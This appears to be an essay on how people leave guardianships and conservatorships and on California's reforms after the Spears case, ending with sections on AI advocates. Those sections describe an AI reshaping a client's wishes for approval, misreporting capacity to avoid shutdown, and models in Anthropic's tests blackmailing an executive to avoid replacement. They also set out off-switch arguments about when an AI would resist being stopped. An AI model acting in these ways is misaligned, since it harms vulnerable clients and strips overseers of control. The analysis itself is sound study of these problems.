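Spears's wealth worsened the problem of people profiting from a conservatorship. Her conservators and lawyers earned millions of dollars from her estate, whereas someone living on disability benefits has little that anyone could profit from managing.

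Like most people under guardianship, though, she lost control over nearly everything at once. A judge can order a limited guardianship, which removes only specific rights, and most states' laws favour this. But *Understanding the Gap*, a law review article, reports that most orders remove rights wholesale. It cites a 2007 national study in which fewer than 10 per cent of guardianships were limited.

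### How many people regain their rights

Every state has a procedure for ending a guardianship and restoring the person's rights. Jenica Cassidy charted these laws state by state for the American Bar Association in 2013 and wrote a law review article on the subject, *Restoration of Rights in the Termination of Adult Guardianship* (2015). A court can end a guardianship if the person has regained the ability to make decisions, if she now has enough help to make them, or if new evidence shows that she does not meet the legal standard for needing a guardian.

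Cassidy then worked with Erica Wood and Pamela Teaster, a gerontologist at Virginia Tech, to study how often this happens. They collected the first data on restoration from more than one state and published it in 2017. They found 275 termination cases in four states over three years, or about 23 per state per year.

Even if all those cases ended in release, calculating a rate would also require the number of people under guardianship. Wood and Pogach wrote that it was "impossible to state how rare" restoration is because the states have so little data.

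A high success rate among people who petition would not show that most people who no longer need a guardianship get out of it, either. Suppose that 1,000 people in a state are under guardianships they no longer need, that 20 of them petition, and that 15 win. Court files would show that 75 per cent of petitions succeed, but 985 people would still be under guardianship.

The people who petition are also unlikely to be typical of those under guardianship. Pollock and Rusciano point out that a petitioner has to follow court rules and gather medical evidence, which is hard for anyone without a lawyer. Those who manage it probably have more ability, or more help, than those who don't. Spears asked to leave in 2014 and 2016 without filing a petition, so a study of petitions from those years would have missed her.

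### What stops people from getting out

Wood and colleagues list several obstacles to restoration, many of which arise before a judge hears any evidence. People may not know they can ask for their rights back, may have no regular court review, or may be unable to get to court or find a lawyer. If the case reaches a judge, the guardian may oppose it, there may be too little medical evidence, or no one may have thought to tell the court what help the person has.

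The best recent evidence on lawyers comes from cases about whether to impose a guardianship, rather than end one. NCCRC, a national coalition that campaigns for free lawyers in civil cases, describes a 2024 study from Maine in its *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*. Between 2019 and 2021, 75 per cent of people facing guardianship there had no appointed lawyer, as did 90 per cent of those with developmental disabilities. People with a lawyer were significantly less likely to end up under a full guardianship.

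Some of that difference may be due to the cases rather than the lawyers. If people have to ask for a lawyer, those who do are likely to be more capable, or more opposed to the guardianship, than those who don't. That is also a reason to appoint lawyers without waiting for a request, because the people who most need one may be the least able to ask.

A guardian can determine whether a termination case succeeds or fails, according to Wood and Pogach. Some guardians oppose release because they fear others will exploit the person, and some because they have a financial interest. Others support it or file the petition themselves. The National Guardianship Association's standards require a guardian to seek to end or limit the guardianship in several situations, including when the person "expresses the desire to challenge the necessity of all or part" of it.

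Under these professional standards, a person's wish to challenge the guardianship is reason enough for the guardian to go to court, even if the guardian thinks the person is wrong. This contradicts a common defence of inaction, that a guardian who believes the guardianship is necessary has no reason to go to court. Whether a court can enforce the standards depends on the state.

### The standard of proof

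How much evidence a person needs to leave guardianship depends heavily on where she lives. Together, Wood and Pogach and the slides give figures for 2018 that add up to 51, presumably the fifty states and the District of Columbia. The table applies each rule to two hypothetical people, one who is 40 per cent likely to need a guardian, based on the evidence, and one who is 60 per cent likely.

| Rule for ending a guardianship | Places with the rule | 40 per cent likely to need a guardian | 60 per cent likely |
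|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent must prove the need by clear and convincing evidence | 2 | Released | Released |
| Person must prove her case on the balance of probabilities | 7 | Released | Stays |
| Person must prove her case by clear and convincing evidence | 8 | Stays | Stays |
| No standard in the statute | 34 | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

The first rule comes from the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2017 and that applies only in states that adopt it. A person who wants to end her guardianship has to make only a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody rebutted it. Anyone who wants the guardianship to continue then has to prove that the person under guardianship still meets the test for appointing a guardian.

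The uniform act also addresses other problems that arose in Spears's case. It entitles the person under guardianship to a lawyer of her choice and limits what a guardian can charge for time spent opposing her release. The guardian must tell the court immediately if the person becomes able to exercise rights she had lost. Unless the judge has good cause not to, the court must give her the same procedural protections when she tries to end the guardianship as when somebody first asked for it. By 2018, eighteen states had similar language on those protections, but only two had adopted the rule on proof.

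### Supported decision-making as a way out

Wood and Pogach describe a woman in her mid-thirties in Washington, DC, who couldn't consent to lifesaving treatment during a medical crisis. A relative became her guardian to consent for her. She survived and moved to a nursing home, then wanted to leave. She was apparently able to live in the community, but her guardian would not help her or the nursing home plan the move.

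As in Spears's case, the guardianship began with an emergency and continued after it was over. But the dispute was about where she would live, and there is no suggestion that her guardian was making money from her. Pogach represented her through Disability Rights DC, a free legal service, and she regained her rights, so Pogach's account comes from the winning side.

Someone who was briefly too ill to make decisions may be able to argue that she has recovered and no longer needs a guardian. That argument does not help a person with a lifelong intellectual disability, whose abilities may be the same as when the guardianship began. With supported decision-making, she can instead show that she is able to make decisions with help from people she has chosen.

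In 2018, the Wayne County Superior Court in Indiana ended the guardianship of Jamie Beck, a 27-year-old woman. She had shown that, with a written supported decision-making agreement and the other services she already used, she no longer met the state's legal definition of "incompetent". It was the first case of its kind in Indiana. The same month, a judge in Washington, DC, ended an 87-year-old woman's guardianship on similar grounds.

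An earlier and better-known case was Jenny Hatch's, in Virginia in 2013. Hatch, who has Down syndrome, wanted to live with two friends instead of in a group home. The judge made the friends her guardians for only one year and expected them to help her make her own decisions after that. Because the order had an end date, Hatch did not have to return to court and prove that she had changed.

These cases show that a court can accept the argument, but not how often courts do. Wood and Pogach chose them because they were pioneering successes, and all three women had free lawyers from disability rights organisations.

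The same reasoning could have helped Spears contest one ground for her permanent order, the complexity of her business, because she could afford advisers. It would have helped less with the other ground, undue influence, because someone who is easily pressured may also be pressured by her supporters.

### What California changed in 2021

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Assembly Bill No. 1194* (AB 1194) on 30 September 2021, the day after Judge Penny suspended Jamie Spears. The law took effect on 1 January 2022, seven weeks after Britney Spears's conservatorship ended.

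Under AB 1194, the court must accept the lawyer a conservatee says she prefers, even one who is not on its list. The rule also covers a person "alleged to lack legal capacity", so a finding like the one Commissioner Goetz made about Spears in 2008 would no longer be enough to reject her lawyer. The judge can disqualify a lawyer who has a conflict of interest or can't represent her zealously. A judge who suspected that Adam Streisand was working for someone else could still have investigated him, but could have rejected him only after finding a problem with him.

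The lawyer must also be a "zealous, independent advocate representing the wishes of their client". The earlier law left it unclear whether Samuel Ingham had to follow Spears's decision about petitioning, but he would have to now.

Besides reversing the burden of proof for ending a conservatorship, AB 1194 requires the judge to end it unless clear and convincing evidence shows that it is still the least restrictive way to protect the person. This applies even if she still meets the criteria for a conservator. In 2016, someone could have argued that Spears met the criteria because she remained susceptible to undue influence. The least-restrictive requirement would have been harder to satisfy, since a restraining order had already kept Sam Lutfi away from her.

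If the judge decides that the conservatorship should continue, the judge must then consider whether to reduce the conservator's powers.

AB 1194 also makes it riskier for a conservator to oppose the person he represents. Previously, he could charge the estate for an unsuccessful challenge if the court found that he had acted in good faith and in her best interests. Now he can do so only if he proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that he met both conditions and did her no harm.

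Another provision forbids most conservators from hiring a company in which they have a financial interest. It would probably not have stopped Jamie Spears from hiring Tri Star, because he owed the firm money rather than owning part of it.

### What California changed in 2022

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1663* (2022), or AB 1663, followed a year later. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. It deals more with people who never file a petition.

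A conservatee doesn't have to file a petition to ask for her conservatorship to end. If she tells the court that she wants it to end, the court must appoint a lawyer for her and set a hearing, unless it has held a termination hearing in the past 12 months. Even then, the judge must set a hearing if there is good cause.

This rule comes closest to fixing what went wrong for Spears in 2014 and 2016, but AB 1663 does not define a "communication from the conservatee". Her requests reached the judge indirectly, first through Ingham and then through a court investigator. A judge could reasonably count both, though a reluctant judge might insist on hearing from her directly.

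The court must also send every conservatee a plain-language list of their rights within 30 days of the conservatorship starting and every year after that. The list must include the right to marry, to have a lawyer and to ask a judge to end the conservatorship. Spears was mistaken about her right to marry in 2014 and still mistaken in 2021. A mailed list might have corrected her, unless someone else opened her mail and kept it from her.

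AB 1663 also makes it harder to start a conservatorship. The petitioner has to describe the alternatives they considered, any they tried and for how long, and why those alternatives were not enough. Alternatives include powers of attorney and supported decision-making agreements, and the law created a legal framework for the latter. The judge must consider what the person could do with support, as well as what they can do alone.

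If both the conservator and the conservatee want the conservatorship to end and nobody objects, the judge may now end it without hearing evidence. Spears's case ended in much the same way. But the provision doesn't help a conservatee whose conservator refuses to agree.

| California rule | Source | Does it depend on new funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatee can choose her lawyer, who must argue for her wishes | AB 1194 | No |
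| Conservatorship ends unless clear and convincing evidence shows it is still needed | AB 1194 | No |
| Court investigator visits every year, and the court then considers ending the conservatorship | AB 1194, revised by AB 1663 | Yes |
| Fines for conservators who abuse conservatees | AB 1194 | Yes |
| Conservatee's message to the court leads to a lawyer and a hearing | AB 1663 | No |
| Yearly list of rights | AB 1663 | No |
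| Staff at each court to advise on alternatives | AB 1663 | Yes |

### The reforms that wait for money

Courts do not have to carry out the new yearly reviews until the Legislature funds them, and this matters most for conservatees who cannot ask to leave. The stricter test applies only once there is a hearing. A conservatee can get a hearing by contacting the court, but someone who can't communicate, or is too frightened to, depends on a regular review.

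An earlier version of AB 1194 would have made the court's existing duties to supervise conservatorships compulsory by removing the funding conditions on them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version that Newsom signed kept those conditions and added new ones.

Courts had been neglecting reviews before that. *AB 1194-Burden on Conservators* (2021), a set of slides from the bar association SBCBA, notes that courts "generally" did not follow the existing rule on six-month visits.

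AB 1194 requires courts to tell the state's licensing bureau when they punish a professional fiduciary, a person who manages other people's affairs for a living. Lawmakers had still not funded this duty by 2026, according to a report republished by the Times of San Diego that cited a spokesperson for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.

### Other states and Congress

In Nevada, a person who wants to end a guardianship must prove that ending it would be in her best interests. This is difficult because she could be able to manage on her own and still fail to persuade a judge that she would be better off without a guardian. A 2025 bill in the Nevada Legislature proposed that a supported decision-making agreement could be enough instead.

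New Mexico's Supreme Court took a simpler step in 2025 and adopted a bill of rights for adults with a guardian. NCEA's *Reviewing State Laws that Protect the Rights of Adults with a Guardian* reports that ten other states, including Texas and Florida, have laws that set out such rights. A list of rights can help people who don't know they may ask to end their guardianship, but they still need a lawyer and a judge who will hear them.

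Congress has done less. In July 2021, Representatives Charlie Crist and Nancy Mace introduced the FREE Act, which would have let people ask a court to replace their private guardian with a public one without having to prove misconduct. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on conservatorships that September, the day before Penny suspended Jamie Spears. The FREE Act lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, and a Senate bill promoting alternatives to guardianship lapsed two years later.

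The FREE Act might have removed Jamie Spears sooner, but replacing a guardian does not end a guardianship. Britney Spears remained under conservatorship after Jodi Montgomery's appointment in 2019.

### Whether more people are getting out

There appears to be no published count of how many Californians have left conservatorships since the reforms, so nobody can say whether the number has risen. The same is true of the other states.

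AB 1194 required the Judicial Council to study how well the courts handle conservatorships and to report by January 2024. California's *Probate Code section 1458* now sets the deadline at 1 January 2027. The California Elder Justice Coalition is doing the research and will review at least 2,000 case files, according to its *Conservatorship Study*. The research team includes Teaster and Wood, who worked on the 2017 study of restoration.

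Their report is unlikely to show whether the reforms worked. It will use cases from the 2018–19 financial year, before either act existed. The Judicial Council of California's *Conservatorship* page lists the figures the report must contain, including petitions to appoint a conservator, investigations, review hearings, and challenges to a conservator's actions or pay. The list does not include terminations.

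To find out whether the reforms worked, a researcher would need to know, for each year before and after 2022, how many people were under conservatorship, how many asked to leave and how many succeeded. Even then, the number of releases could be misleading. If judges now reject more of the weaker petitions to appoint a conservator, fewer people will enter conservatorships they don't need, so there will be fewer such people to release later.

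### The risk of letting people go

Making it easier to leave a guardianship will sometimes expose people to exploitation. Under California's new test, if the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a person needs a conservator, the judge will probably have to release her, and about six in ten such releases will be mistakes. A new petition can put a conservator back in charge, but by then someone may have taken her savings.

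However, the law already accepts this risk for everyone else, since the same evidence would be too weak to appoint a guardian in the first place. It is hard to see why a person should have less protection for her freedom because a court once took it away. A judge can weigh the earlier ruling, as evidence that she needs help, along with the other evidence.

Having a fiduciary does not reliably prevent exploitation either. In 2026 the California news site CalMatters reported that state prosecutors had accused a professional fiduciary and his partner of stealing $6 million from elderly clients. According to court filings, the fiduciary wrote himself 19 cheques totalling $670,000 from one client's accounts in a single year. He left the cheque numbers out of his report to the court, and a Los Angeles judge approved it anyway. These are allegations, and one case cannot show how common such thefts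 are.

Supported decision-making also carries a risk, because the person chooses her own supporters and normally no judge checks them. In January 2008, Spears might well have chosen Lutfi. If her family's allegations against him were true, which he denied, a supported decision-making agreement would have made his role look legitimate without making her any safer. For someone in that position, a court could combine support from people she trusts with a restraining order against a particular person, and she would still be in charge of her own life.

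Researchers could measure how often people come to harm after leaving guardianship by following them for several years and comparing their losses with those of people whose petitions narrowly failed. No such study seems to exist, so judges have to weigh the danger of releasing someone without knowing how large it is.

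## How an AI advocate's mandate could outlast its purpose

A judge reviewing a guardianship relies on others to report what the person under it wants and whether that person could now manage alone. Researchers have begun to test whether AI could do some of this work. An AI advocate is an AI system authorised to speak or decide for people who cannot instruct it, such as young children, adults who have lost capacity, or people not yet born. Its mandate sets whom it speaks for, what it may do and for how long.

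Entrenchment is the process by which holding a mandate makes it harder to end, whether or not anyone intends this. Much of what kept Spears's conservatorship in place could also keep an AI advocate in place, and AI adds some factors that have no close parallel in her case.

### What exists and what is only proposed

No court is publicly known to have appointed an AI system as anyone's guardian. Some laws would not allow it. A guardianship bill in the Colorado General Assembly, for example, defines a guardian as "an individual" aged at least 21. In October 2025, experts told Ars Technica for its article *Should an AI copy of you help decide* that no hospital had deployed an "AI surrogate" to help decide for patients, though a researcher at a public hospital in Seattle was taking the first steps towards a trial.

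The nearest thing to a legal role for an AI is in a draft will. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE mother writes ChatGPT into will to guide son's upbringing* (2026), a mother in Abu Dhabi wants her son's future guardians to consult ChatGPT before major decisions, such as choosing his school or the country he lives in. They would give it a written record of her values and the facts of the situation. The draft gives ChatGPT no authority over the boy and forbids anyone to claim that it knows what his mother would have decided. As of October 2026, no court had registered or approved the will.

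The best evidence on how people respond to an AI advocate comes from a small experiment in advance care planning, where people record their wishes about treatment before they lose the ability to express them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called ACPAgent on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and tested it with 15 people aged 40 or over in four workshops in Singapore.

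Participants first told ACPAgent which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios about a worsening illness. For each, they chose whether they would want CPR (an attempt to restart the heart) before seeing ACPAgent's recommendation. The program used their answers and comments in its next recommendation.

After reading ACPAgent's reasons, participants said they agreed with it in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7 per cent. It matched their own earlier choices less often, according to a decision-by-decision count from the study's results.

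| Result | Decisions (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ACPAgent matched the choice the person had already made | 56 | 74.7 per cent |
| ACPAgent recommended the opposite, and the person then agreed with it | 9 | 12 per cent |
| ACPAgent recommended the opposite, and the person disagreed | 10 | 13.3 per cent |
| For comparison: a fixed rule of CPR in the first two scenarios and none in the other three would have matched | 53 | 70.7 per cent |

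The fixed rule does almost as well as ACPAgent, even though it ignores everything participants said about themselves. The comparison makes the rule look better than it is, since only someone who had already seen the answers could have chosen it. Still, with so few people and such simple scenarios, the study is weak evidence that ACPAgent learned what made each person different.

None of the participants had lost capacity, and each attended only one session. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that describing the agent as personalised may have made people trust it more. Doctors in Singapore do not have to follow an advance care plan when deciding on resuscitation, so even a perfect ACPAgent could not have bound them.

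### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Other researchers want to predict the wishes of patients who have left no instructions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to 2014. That year, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested surveying many people and using the results to predict a patient's choice from facts such as age and religion. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a typical member of a group.

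*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea of predicting a patient's preferences with a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records. The team has not finished and tested a detailed prototype. Another team's similar system reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, about as good as human relatives, who get a patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

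Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model is unnecessary if the patient's messages state what she wanted, because her family should read them directly, with the date and context. If the messages don't state it, Marchegiani argues, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while sounding like her. Marchegiani proposes using AI to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word.

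This is persuasive when a patient has discussed the decision or has said nothing relevant. It is less persuasive when hundreds of messages together suggest a view that none of them states. Spouses often guess a patient's wishes from that kind of evidence.

### A duty of loyalty

Another group of proposals concerns fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else. Doctors and lawyers owe this duty to the people they serve. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) says that chatbots do not currently owe it to their users and argues that the companies behind them should. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) set out a procedure for organisations that already have such duties. Designers would identify whom the system serves, assess those people's best interests, and then build and audit the system to serve those interests.

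*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) reports an early test of whether language models could recognise this duty in examples drawn from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 78 per cent, and a 2020 model 27 per cent. Those models are long out of date, and recognising disloyalty in a court opinion is much easier than noticing it in one's own employer.

A duty of loyalty would give clients someone to sue, but it would not set an end date for the mandate. Spears's conservators already owed her such a duty. The duty is also based on the client's best interests, and Erickson accepts that a loyal system would sometimes refuse a user's requests. A provider could then refuse a client's request to switch the system off and claim to be acting loyally.

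### The advocate as a witness to its client's ability

An AI advocate that spoke to its client every day would have the fullest record of how well she reasons. A judge deciding whether she still needed the advocate would want that record, so the advocate would supply the main evidence on whether to end its own mandate. In 2008, the lawyer appointed for Spears similarly helped establish that she could not hire a different lawyer.

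Samuel Ingham had spent 15 minutes with Spears, whereas an AI advocate could have years of conversations with its client. That should make its evidence better, but it would also make the evidence harder to contradict, because an outside psychiatrist who met the client for an hour would know much less about her.

A system that predicts a patient's preferences tries to work out what she wanted when she last had capacity. Even an accurate prediction doesn't show whether she has regained capacity. If she partly recovers and asks for something else, the system may be wrong about her old wishes, she may have changed her mind, or she may still be too ill to decide.

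Earp and colleagues recognise this difficulty and say that staff should ask such patients about their present wishes as far as possible. They add that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before her illness. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences unpredictably. An advocate that perfectly preserved every client's earlier wishes would therefore misrepresent some clients.

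### Control over what the client hears and says

Some clients would be unable to communicate without the advocate. It might explain a hospital letter to a woman with a brain injury, then turn her halting reply into a paragraph for the judge. Each summary leaves something out. If she says "I don't want this any more", the advocate has to decide whether she means her lunch, her medication or the advocate itself.

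Spears's requests to leave also reached the judge through other people, and no petition followed. But she was eventually able to phone the court and speak for 20 minutes, which a client who can communicate only through the advocate cannot do.

The most extreme case would be a system that reads brain signals. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that users can't directly check how such a system interprets them, and warn that it could steer a user's choice before the user was aware of any influence. They propose building duties of loyalty and confidentiality into the technology. Present systems are far from reading arbitrary thoughts, so this is a concern about future devices.

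People around the client can filter information too. Under the Abu Dhabi will, the guardian would supply the facts about each decision. A guardian who wanted to move the boy to another country could describe the new school in detail and barely mention his friends. ChatGPT's answer would then look like independent support for a decision the guardian had already made.

### Income that depends on the mandate

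An AI system's provider needs revenue even though the system itself doesn't. If the provider charged each client $20 a month, a million clients would bring in $240 million a year, and the provider would lose $240 a year for every client who no longer needed the service. Jamie Spears likewise earned a salary and commissions only while his daughter's conservatorship continued.

Each client would bring in a tiny sum compared with his commissions, so the company would have little reason to fight to keep any particular person. But it would have a strong reason to resist a general rule that made leaving easier, or to put off building a good test of whether clients had recovered. Erickson makes a similar point about current chatbots, which companies design to keep people talking even when that may be bad for them.

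One ACPAgent participant saw this problem and said his trust in the system would depend on "who's running the bot, who owns the bot". Other participants considered the agent neutral because it had no stake in the outcome. That may be true of the software, but the company that sells it does have a stake.

A public agency or charity could run an advocate without earning anything from each client, which would probably make it easier to let clients go. But its staff, budget and reputation would still depend on the programme.

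### Credit for success and failure

Spears's improvement and her setbacks both counted in favour of her conservatorship. A family could apply the same reasoning to an AI advocate that manages a man's money. If nobody cheats him, they could credit the advocate, and if someone does, they could ask it to supervise him more closely.

An AI advocate would probably produce more persuasive evidence of its usefulness. It could report blocking 40 suspicious payments in a year, and the provider could show a judge the list. But the judge could not tell from the list how many of those payments the man would have refused without help.

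### Institutions that come to depend on it

According to *ChatGPT, please look after my son* in *Spear's*, the guardian in the Abu Dhabi case would have to record each answer from the AI and "any reason for departing from the output". A guardian who followed the answer would not have to explain why. If relatives later challenged the choice of school, the guardian could easily defend it by saying that ChatGPT had recommended it. ChatGPT could therefore end up settling most questions about the boy's life without any formal authority.

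The draft does contain safeguards. The guardian would review the arrangement every year until the boy turned 18, his wishes would count for more as he grew up, and a separate human adviser would check the arrangement at least once a year.

The dependence could grow much greater once banks and hospitals accepted instructions from an AI advocate. They would write the advocate into their contracts and train their staff to use it, and they might stop employing the people who used to meet with patients and relatives. Ending the mandate would then require undoing these changes. Spears's Las Vegas contract reportedly depended on her conservatorship in a similar way.

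*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar process across whole societies. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI takes over more of those roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power. On a smaller scale, a hospital that no longer needs relatives to make decisions has less reason to return their calls. The paper's argument is about the future and can't yet be tested at the scale of a society.

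Clients without relatives would be the most at risk of an AI advocate's mandate outlasting its purpose. Six of the 15 people in the ACPAgent study could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. People in that position have the most to gain from an AI advocate, but also the fewest people who might notice that it was no longer needed and ask a court to end its mandate.

### Shaping the wishes it reports

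Human guardians influence the people in their care, often without meaning to. An AI advocate could do the same while also being the main way to find out what its client wants, and training could make it steadily better at getting her approval.

Suppose a woman wants to live in her own flat, but a group home is easier to arrange. A system trained to satisfy clients could find her a flat, or it could talk her into preferring the group home. If its score depends only on how she feels afterwards, both count as success. Scoring it on her original wish would remove the reward for persuading her, but the system would have to resist her if she sincerely changed her mind.

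Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in their 2024 paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They showed that training methods which assume people's preferences stay the same can reward a system for changing those preferences. They then compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each one either permitted influence the person might not want or made the system too cautious.

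The nine decisions in which ACPAgent's users switched to the opposite answer could be a small example of such influence. One man, who had never heard of advance care planning, made three of them in a row. He first refused CPR and ACPAgent recommended it, then he wanted CPR and it recommended against it, and then he refused again and it recommended CPR. He agreed with the agent each time. That looks more like deference than a considered change of mind, though he may also have misunderstood the question.

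Other participants may have learned something about themselves. One woman said she didn't know how to speak for herself, and that the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Helping someone find her own words is a large part of good advocacy, but from outside it can look the same as giving her new opinions.

Sim and colleagues could detect the nine changes only because participants had to choose before they saw the recommendation. If a client can't state a choice before an advocate recommends one, there would be no such record of the advocate's influence.

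### Millions of clients, and some who can never object

Jamie Spears was conservator to one person, but a single AI system could serve a million and repeat the same mistake with many of them. Suppose that 20,000 of those clients recover their capacity each year and the system fails to recognise the recovery of a quarter of them, perhaps because they speak an unusual dialect. If the system makes the same errors at every yearly review, those 5,000 people will still be under its mandate after three reviews. If independent human reviewers each missed a quarter at random, about 313 of the 20,000 would remain (20,000 × 0.25³).

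Scale could also help correct errors. Someone studying 5,000 similar errors could find the pattern, and one correction to the software might release everyone affected, faster than anyone could correct thousands of human guardians.

A judge would find it much harder to remove an AI advocate altogether than to replace a human conservator. A court could replace Jamie Spears with an accountant in one afternoon, but a judge who lost confidence in an AI advocate with a million clients would have to consider who would look after all of them.

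People who have not been born can't object while an AI advocate is speaking for them. A child who grows up or an injured adult who recovers could tell a court that their advocate had been wrong. But when someone born in 2060 disagrees with the AI advocate, it can reply that it now represents the people of 2100.

The mandate of an advocate for future people has no natural end. The advocate can still fail its purpose if its idea of what those people will want becomes outdated, but the only people who could say so with authority do not exist yet. Present-day critics could object on their behalf, but they would also be guessing.

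### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

People's attachment to an AI system can also make it hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Some critics had welcomed the removal because of GPT-4o's history of flattery, which had led OpenAI to reverse an update to the model that April.

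Many people, like the protesters, turn to AI for comfort. *When AI Becomes A Friend* (Bolwig, 2026) cites a UK government survey of 2,028 people in which 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. It also cites a September 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found feelings of loss and distress among users after major changes to ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika.

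The protests over GPT-4o are reasonable evidence that users may defend a system others want to replace, and that their protests can delay a company's decision. This did not require GPT-4o to have any goals of its own. An AI advocate that had spoken for a disabled man for ten years would probably inspire more loyalty than a general chatbot, both in him and in his family.

The comparison fails in important ways. GPT-4o had no legal authority over its users, who had chosen it, could leave whenever they liked, and could say publicly what they thought. Spears and the protesters outside the court wanted the conservatorship to end, while GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep the model. Those defenders were also a small minority by the end. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

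A client's attachment to her AI advocate is difficult for a court to weigh. Bolwig notes that an intense or apparently unwise relationship with an AI does not in itself prove that someone lacks capacity. A judge should take seriously a client's stated wish to keep her advocate. But the advocate may have helped form that wish, so the judge would need some way to hear from her without the advocate's involvement.

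Replacing a model could also harm a client. ACPAgent ran on GPT-4o. A developer could give a user's recorded answers to a newer model, but that might produce different conclusions. One participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the system, but she would be unable to test a newer model after losing capacity.

### Where an AI advocate differs from a conservator

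One reason for optimism is that an AI advocate need not want a salary or fear dismissal. Spears's father had personal reasons to stay, including his pay and his pride in what he saw as saving her. A system without such motives might report a client's recovery as readily as her decline.

A court could also inspect much more of an AI advocate's work than of a human lawyer's. Nobody outside their conversations knows exactly what Ingham told Spears about her right to petition, whereas an AI system could keep a record of every word it exchanged with its client. The provider might still resist disclosure on the grounds of medical privacy and trade secrets, which were also cited by the people who wanted Spears's file sealed.

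A transcript also doesn't explain why the system gave a particular answer. Marchegiani points out that once developers have trained a model on a patient's messages, it is practically impossible to tell from an answer whether it reflects something the patient wrote or the model's plausible guess. A lawyer could read every conversation and still not know the basis for the advocate's account of her client.

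The third difference is that a court could run copies of the advocate with different instructions. One copy could argue for what the client says she wants and another for her best interests. Ingham had to choose between those roles. But both copies would have the same blind spots and would probably come from the same company.

These advantages mostly help against entrenchment caused by the advocate's own aims. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might describe its client as helpless so that nobody switched it off. Some evidence suggests that models can act to avoid replacement. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes simulated tests in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other options, so the tests don't show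 how often this would happen in practice.

An advocate with no aims of its own could become just as hard to remove. Its provider would still lose money when a client left, a guardian would find it safer to follow its advice than to explain a disagreement, and the judge would depend on its records. All of this could happen even if the system obeyed its instructions perfectly, so making AI more obedient would not prevent it.

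It may not always be possible to separate the two. Benthall and Shekman point out that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to get uninformed consent from users without any designer intending it. A provider that trained its advocate to increase renewals could end up with one that described clients as slightly less capable than they were. This could happen even if the system did not care about its own survival and nobody at the company had asked it to mislead a judge. An inspector who looked only for a hidden wish to stay in charge would miss the problem, because it came from the provider's choice of what to reward.

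## Rules for ending an AI advocate's mandate

Two ways to keep an AI advocate removable are to design software that lets people switch it off and to write rules for the people around it. The first approach works least well for the clients who most need an advocate.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason of its own to let someone switch it off. They imagined a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot is considering some action and has three options:

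- It can act at once, without giving the human a say.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the human always chooses correctly for herself, she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better, even if the robot is already confident that the action is good.

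Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a robot could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot calculates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the robot asks, Alice agrees nine times in ten, and those bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth slightly more, at 40.5 (0.9 × 45).

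An AI advocate built this way would treat a client's attempt to end its mandate as evidence that the mandate was bad for her, so it would have no reason to obstruct her.

### Clients whose choices carry little information

This result depends on the human's choice reliably reflecting what she wants. Neth adds a small chance that Alice's answer is misleading, perhaps because the robot mishears her or she is deceiving herself. If that chance is *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*. When *e* is above about 1.2 per cent, the robot does better by booking without asking.

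A court normally appoints someone to speak for an adult because it has found her choices much less reliable than that. Suppose the advocate is deciding whether to continue its mandate, the values are the same as in the hotel booking, and it puts the chance of a misleading answer from the client at 30 per cent. Asking her is then worth 28.2, while continuing without asking is still worth 40. The court's finding that her choices are unreliable, which justified the mandate, therefore also removes the advocate's reason to let her end it.

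Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limit. They wrote that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an unaccompanied toddler "a big red off switch", but that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose reasoning is unaffected.

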